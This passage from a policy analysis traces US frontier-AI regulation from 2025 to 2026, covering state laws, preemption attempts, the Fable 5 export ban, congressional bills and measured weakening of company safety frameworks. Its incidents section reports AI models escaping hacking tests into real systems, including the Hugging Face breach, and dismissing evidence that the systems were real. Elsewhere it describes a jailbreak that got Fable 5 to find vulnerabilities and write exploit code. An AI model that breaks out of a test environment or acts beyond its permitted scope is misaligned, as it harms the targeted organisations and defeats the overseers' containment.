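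The government has been slow to make the threat concrete. Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, reports that on 30 September 2026 states were still waiting for guidance on the surplus and senators of both parties were asking for it. California accepted $1.4 billion of broadband money in November, but Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reports that the money was for building networks and that the dispute over its conditions concerned telecoms rules.

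Even so, the threat seems to have deterred some states. MultiState reports that it influenced Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills in 2026, and that the White House also put direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that 29 states had still enacted AI laws by mid-year, and suggested that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws more than it reduced the number of laws passed.

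Virginia's caution matters little to frontier developers, because a single large state can regulate all of them. The states with frontier safety laws were also among the least likely to give in to federal pressure. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, dismissed the threat in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Her bill had passed almost unanimously, so many Republicans must have voted for it.

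### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", which the December order couldn't do. The request is in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which has four pages and 27 recommendations, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the request covers state laws that regulate AI development.

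For a frontier developer, the framework would have had nearly the same effect as a moratorium on state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that it would protect developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new federal agency to write rules. The framework also offered opponents some concessions, including protections for children, which might have split the coalition that defeated the earlier attempts. But the AI safety advocates in that coalition would have lost the state laws they cared about most and received little in return.

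The recommendations are not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*), so they changed no company's legal duties. Tech companies praised them, but Bloomberg Government thought a lack of consensus in Congress could make the effort fail. Two days before the framework appeared, Blackburn had released her own draft bill, which would preempt state laws that conflict with it. Neither the recommendations nor her bill had become law by June, when two House members proposed a three-year ban on state rules for model development.

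### What the election spending shows

In August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium, opponents of state AI laws launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Tech Brew describes it as a $100 million operation backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Bores, who was running for Congress.

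AI safety advocates responded by planning a rival network that aimed to raise $50 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and candidates who favour them.

The size of these donations gives a rough idea of what the donors thought was at stake. Suppose Leading the Future expected that spending $100 million would make strict AI rules 10 percentage points less likely. The spending would be worthwhile only if those rules would cost its donors at least $1 billion. If it expected a reduction of only 1 point, the rules would have to cost them at least $10 billion.

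Neither figure makes sense as a response to SB 53, whose maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The donors were probably more worried about possible future laws, such as ones that would delay new models or make developers liable for what their models do. They may also have wanted to make an example of Bores to deter other legislators from writing similar bills.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Donations may understate what the industry stood to lose, because a donor pays for its whole contribution but shares the benefit with every other AI company. They could also overstate it if some donors were buying goodwill with the administration or acting on principle. Brockman's money is also not OpenAI's, and an investor with shares in dozens of start-ups worries about many rules that don't affect frontier models.

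Anthropic's donation is not a measure of fear of regulation, because the money went to the side that wanted more regulation. The donation is consistent with the company's earlier support for SB 53.

The donations suggest only that the outcome was uncertain and that elections could affect it, since there is little point in spending money against a law that is certain to pass or certain to fail. They don't show that the donors thought strict rules were likely. Donating may have been cheaper for them than stronger frameworks, as lobbying was for the company in the toy example.

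### Low federal risk, mild state laws

Developers faced almost no threat of binding federal rules throughout this period. The administration opposed new duties on developers, and the main proposals in Congress would have removed rules.

The threat from state laws depended partly on whether the federal government would override them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expected state laws to cost it $60 million if they survived. If it gave the moratorium a 50% chance of passing in June 2025, the expected cost was $30 million. If it put the chance of preemption at 10% after the Senate vote, the expected cost rose to $54 million. The vote would then have nearly doubled the threat without any action by the states.

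New York and California continued to pass their own AI laws during the federal attempts to override them. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while the moratorium was still before Congress, and Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 three months after the moratorium failed. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's December order.

Hochul signed the bill on condition that legislators weaken it. Federal pressure may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and she had her own objections to the bill. The Associated Press attributes the general retreat from broader AI bills to governors who thought them too hard on the industry. The threat of strict state laws was therefore also fading for local reasons.

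The threat from American law was probably at its lowest between January and June 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, and Congress might have blocked whatever the states did next. The threat grew again after the Senate vote, but only mild laws followed, and they mostly let developers set their own standards. By March 2026 a developer had good reason to comply with SB 53 and prepare for the RAISE Act, but little reason to fear that American legislators would soon demand much more.

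## The return of the federal threat, April to December 2026

In March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress to override state AI laws. Less than three months later, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide. Officials changed course mainly because Anthropic had built a model that was unusually good at hacking, though there had been no accident.

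### Mythos and the idea of a licence

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April but did not release it to the public. The company gave access only to organisations that run or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. The model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

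By early May the White House was considering whether the government should vet new models before companies could sell them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went much further, saying developers should release such models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The FDA approves new medicines, so Hassett was describing something close to the licences that Altman had proposed to the Senate three years earlier.

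Mythos was probably not the only reason for the change. One source told Axios that officials had begun work on a related plan before Mythos came out (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Under that plan, the Pentagon would lead safety tests of the AI that federal, state and local governments use. But nobody in the administration had publicly compared AI models to medicines before April, and Bullock also dates the shift to the Mythos announcement.

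### An order signed at the second attempt

The administration dropped the idea of compulsory reviews by the end of the month. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down Hassett's remarks inside the administration (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). Officials drafted a voluntary order instead and invited the heads of the main AI companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May.

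The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that some of the executives were already on planes to Washington. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Since the previous evening he had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March.

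The draft that Trump refused to sign was mild. A developer could ask the government whether its model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give officials access for up to 90 days before release. The text expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. Sacks objected that voluntary reviews might later become compulsory, so he evidently thought binding rules were a real possibility. Other Trump allies wanted such rules, and days before the ceremony Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

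Trump signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps the clause against licensing and now limits the government's early access to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of how well they can hack. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice-President Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the shorter period a minor win for the tech industry in the firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought Sacks had delayed the order but failed to stop it, and that the signed version was practically the same document.

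The order placed few demands on developers. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, test their models before release. The order doesn't mention safety frameworks and defines a covered model only by its ability to hack, so a developer could take part in the scheme or ignore it without changing its framework.

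### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had filters meant to prevent its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners.

Three days later, at 5:21pm on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

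The concern turned out to be a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code.

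Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason for the ban: military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. That fear is reasonable for a model that is very good at hacking, but it doesn't explain why the government acted against Fable 5 and not against other models that could do what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated.

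On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised the same issue in a letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had judged every developer's models by the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the ban lifted, and whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before the ban.

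The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

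Anthropic also made promises to the government. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three that Lutnick recorded: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with officials on standards for releasing models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

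### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the ban was weak. Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a separate regulation that covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries.

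Nobody had used that regulation to restrict every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that someone who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, while the model stays on the developer's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if Commerce already had that power.

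The government's best reply is that access to a model's answers might amount to access to the technology, because a foreign rival could use the answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this with a comparison to ordinary software. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously work backwards from it to the original source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answers a controlled technology. This seems right, though no court had ruled on the question when Commerce lifted the ban. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued only a week before.

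The weakness of the law had little effect on Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and it was preparing to go public, so a long fight with the government might have hurt it more than going eighteen days without its best models.

### A threat that strong safeguards did not prevent

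The ban was harsher than anything in the state laws. SB 53 allows a fine of $1 million per violation, while the June letter took away a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The ban also took effect immediately, whereas companies usually have months or years to prepare for a bill.

But the ban gave developers less reason to strengthen their frameworks than its severity suggests. Anthropic and outside testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the launch. If that is true, Anthropic had acted as a cautious developer should and still lost its product three days after the launch.

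A threat can grow without giving a developer more reason to strengthen its framework. In the toy example, a developer that faced a 60% chance of a law costing 100 chose a framework of strength 3, and its total expected cost was 51. Suppose it now also sees a 20% chance of an emergency order that would cost it 1,000, and thinks its framework has no effect on that chance. Its total expected cost rises to 251, but its best framework strength is still 3.

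The ban did give developers a reason to make other concessions. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help officials test them, computing power for research and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. These concessions are real, but the companies made them to officials and to one another, and they mostly concern hacking.

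Some observers suspected that politics had also played a part in the June ban. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. There is no proof that this dispute led to the ban, but a developer that believed it did would conclude that good relations with the administration mattered more than a strict framework. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* drew a similar lesson, that AI companies now had to keep the government happy. Altman drew a more encouraging one the day after OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 widely, saying that "you really want to be confident in your safety claims".

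The episode also strengthened the case for a statute. Anthropic said during the ban that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In May, less than three weeks before the ban, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without such a process, the government would improvise under pressure and overreach.

### What the bills would require

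Congress had a serious proposal by then. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a federal override of state laws. Bullock reports that Trahan joined him because of Mythos.

The draft copied much of SB 53, including its rules on publishing a framework, and added two provisions that no state law had. It would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for the frameworks, and it would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The audits in Illinois check only whether a company has complied with the law. The draft would also make CAISI a regulator with $100 million a year, up from a current budget of $15 million, according to Axios.

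On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised bill that covered only frontier models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that three senators were negotiating a third approach: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 attempt at preemption; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The senators had published no text, so the last column of the table is tentative.

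| Provision | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate proposal (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers of the most capable models |
| Main duty | Publish a framework, for which Commerce may set standards | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks |
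| Outside checks | A licensed verifier every six months | A yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers by a licensed verifier | Disputed |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Unknown |
| Power to stop a model | Court injunctions | Emergency orders from the commerce secretary | The government could block a release, and the company could go to court |
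| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Unknown |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Overrides rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws, with the scope unclear |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers a much better reason to write strong frameworks than the June ban did. Under SB 53, a company can comply more easily with a vague framework than with a detailed one. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. The official would also define a "material" change to a framework, which SB 53 leaves undefined. A developer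 that expected the bill to pass would have reason to fill the gaps in its framework early.

The bill's safety standard is looser than it sounds, though. The verifier must decide whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, a model with expected benefits of $10 billion and a 10% chance of causing $50 billion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $5 billion.

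It is also unclear how far a developer would have to obey its verifier. Bullock's main criticism of enforcement in the June draft was that a company might hire a verifier, hand over its records and then ignore the advice. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A verifier that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must also tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

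The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic didn't have in June. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, which would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill would bar federal officials from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way, replacing improvised bans with a more predictable power.

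### A different bargain over state laws

These bills, unlike the 2025 moratorium, would replace state rules with stricter federal ones, so developers could no longer assume that preemption would reduce their obligations.

Preemption of state laws was still the most controversial part of the June draft. Bullock called the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far but thought it would do more harm than good, because it might override far more than the three state safety laws. Courts often judge preemption clauses by what a state law does in practice, so the draft could have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child abuse material. For three years, it would also have stopped states from responding to new dangers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted Brad Carson, the president of ARI, calling it a "generational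 mistake".

The sponsors narrowed the clause in July to target SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which is close to the exchange Bullock had said would be reasonable. The bill still did not move quickly, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no action after its referral to House committees on the day it was introduced. Trahan revised the bill in November, when an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, also appeared. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

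### The incidents of July to September

Until the middle of July, the federal threat had grown without any serious incident. OpenAI then disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

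These incidents killed nobody and did far less damage than the disasters that transformed other industries. But they were actual events, not just warnings about what a model might do, and legislators responded. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to be able to slow down or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). SB 1047 had contained a similar shutdown requirement.

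The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Its 72-hour deadline replaced the 15 days in the June draft. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called this change "probably a good call" after that week's events. The bill would also make developers report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face escape. SB 53 probably did not require this. Trahan later argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that Congress had to act "before the next major incident".

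From late July, incidents and the threat of regulation rose together, as they had after Three Mile Island. A developer that strengthened its framework in October 2026 might have done so because it feared a new law or because its own models' behaviour alarmed it. The three months between Mythos and OpenAI's disclosure are more useful for separating these two explanations, but that is a short period for companies that may take up to a year to respond to a threat.

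Even in those three months, the effect of the threat of regulation can't be separated from the effect of Mythos itself. Mythos increased the threat, but it was also evidence of how dangerous every developer's own next model might be, and a developer could have tightened its rules on hacking for that reason alone. The case that the threat mattered would be stronger if developers had also strengthened the parts of their frameworks that the bills covered but Mythos had no bearing on, such as outside checks on biological risks.

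### Company leaders ask for rules

In September Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Two months later, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies, and giving the government power to block dangerous training. He did not want a general pause, but the law would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

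These proposals are stricter than any framework requirement in SB 53. David Sacks dismissed them as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in such rules, as it did in SB 1047 and SB 53. But the waiting period would mainly burden companies with the strongest models, which include Anthropic, and might help others catch up.

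Amodei's support for a law, whatever his motives, makes a strong framework at Anthropic poor evidence that the company fears regulation. A developer that opposed regulation but still strengthened its framework would be a clearer test.

Trump's position kept changing. According to the Associated Press, he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

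Between those last two statements, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, which gave developers a new Congress to take into account. The bills of 2026 will lapse when it meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again. A Democratic House may well ask for more than the old one did. The House Democrats' AI commission had complained that the Great American AI Act "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Any new bill will still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

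## How the safety frameworks changed, as measured from their texts

Between 2023 and 2026, 75% of the material changes frontier developers made to their existing safety commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text, according to Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026). The paper compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment. Developers also added 173 commitments in the same revisions, so whether the frameworks became weaker overall depends on how much the additions strengthened them.

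### Versions and dates

The table lists the first framework and the main revisions of six developers. The dates come from Zhu's collection of published versions.

| Version | Date | Main additions | Main commitments loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First framework | – |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; internal reports on capabilities and safeguards | Promise to pause (temporary protections now suffice); tests every three months (now six); the sixfold safety buffer |
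| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March and 14 May 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Defining the next level's tests in advance; security against sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports; a public list of safety goals | Promise to pause; fixed protections for much more capable models |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April to 8 July 2026 | More power for Anthropic's trust over outside reviews; public notice of redactions | Sharing complete Risk Reports with all regular staff (now at least 200 people) |
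| OpenAI beta | 18 December 2023 | First framework | – |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | Reports on whether safeguards are sufficient | Access for outside researchers and governments (now discretionary); safeguards may fall if a rival releases a similar model without them |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First framework | – |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each threshold | Not traced by Zhu |
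| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation | A numerical threshold for faster AI research; named safety councils; release decisions may now consider rivals' risks |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 11 new commitments and 10 stronger ones | 6 weaker ones |
| Meta 1.1 | 3 February 2025 | First framework | – |
| Meta 2 | 7 April 2026 | 57 new commitments | The rule against releasing a "high" risk model (now "deploy with mitigations") |
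| Microsoft 1 | 8 February 2025 | First framework | – |
| Microsoft, second version | February 2026 | 8 new commitments | A review of the framework every six months (now twelve) |
| xAI drafts | 10 and 20 February 2025 | First framework, in draft | – |
| xAI, first final version | 20 August 2025 | 7 new commitments | Outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI, second version | 30 December 2025 | 5 new commitments and 3 stronger ones | 1 weaker one |
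| xAI, third version | 30 June 2026 | A general test of whether each risk is acceptable | A numerical limit on how often a model may lie |

Companies have sometimes replaced a framework with an edited file under the same version number. Meta did this with its first framework in March 2025, narrowing its coverage from models that match or exceed the abilities of existing frontier models to only those that exceed them. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way, though most of the edits were trivial.

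### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy involved more material changes than any other revision Zhu traced. It dropped the promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic's protections kept the risk acceptable.

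Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In both versions, Anthropic started from strong protections, which it could lower if its rivals did less. Version 3.0 starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic will raise if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

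Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out when the company will still delay a model. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will wait until its own are as good. Neither rule applies when a competitor without strong protections is close behind. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause, but it doesn't promise one.

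Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters to block help with biological weapons, but gave up promises about the future. For example, it had committed to much stronger security for more capable models, but it now only recommends that the whole industry protect against theft by the most capable states.

In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls "not hard commitments". Some of these goals have still produced results. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 Anthropic finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early.

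Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. That is a reasonable view of what the change meant for Anthropic's behaviour, but the text of version 3.0 clearly requires the company to do less about a dangerous model, while requiring it to tell the public more.

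### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell a clarification from a weakening. Version 2.2 had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

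The higher threshold is met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Version 3.4 defines doubling as two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold a year, their combined effect grows ninefold a year. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine). A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

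In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework added that the pace of progress must actually increase for the threshold to be crossed. Suppose progress would have slowed by half without AI's help, but AI keeps it steady. The pace is then double what it would have been, but this doesn't count. Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend may just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to cross.

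METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

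### How *Silent Revision* counts changes

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. Seven of these developers had published more than one version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of the pairs in full.

In the study, a commitment is any statement in which a company undertakes to do something, whether it "must" do it or only "may". For each commitment in the older version of a framework, the coder looks for its counterpart in the newer one and records whether the commitment stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. A commitment that appears only in the newer version counts as an addition. The coding produced 710 entries.

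A change is material if it alters at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. For instance, Google DeepMind once wrote that its safety case for a model "will be updated through red-teaming", in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It later wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Zhu counts this as a weakening because "may" is less firm than "will".

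Dropping an item from a list is a material change if the list defines what the company has to test, as when a company promises to test for dangers "including" three named ones. It is not material if the items were only examples.

Zhu counts a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Excluding the 54 changes this rule affects lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%. Zhu also groups commitments that moved elsewhere with the weakened ones, but only eight moved, so this hardly affects the result.

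The table shows the results for each pair. "Weaker" includes commitments that the company removed or moved. The last column gives the share of all material changes, including additions, that a reader could not fully identify from the company's account of the revision.

| Revision | Date of newer version | Older commitments traced | Weaker | Stronger | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
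| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| xAI first to second draft | February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI draft to final | August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI August to December | December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
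| Microsoft 1 to second version | February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI December to June | June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

In the study's main count, 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened them. The rows above add up to 307, but the difference is too small to matter. Naver, a South Korean internet company, probably has fewer real additions than the table shows, because only an English summary of its first framework is public.

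Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of the twelve revisions. The exceptions were Meta's revision, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and xAI's version of December 2025. No single company accounts for the overall result. Anthropic has the most weakenings, but the share of weakenings is still 67% without it. With all companies included, the share was 78% in revisions before January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, and 72% afterwards. With so few revisions, that difference is too small to mean much.

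### What the companies loosened

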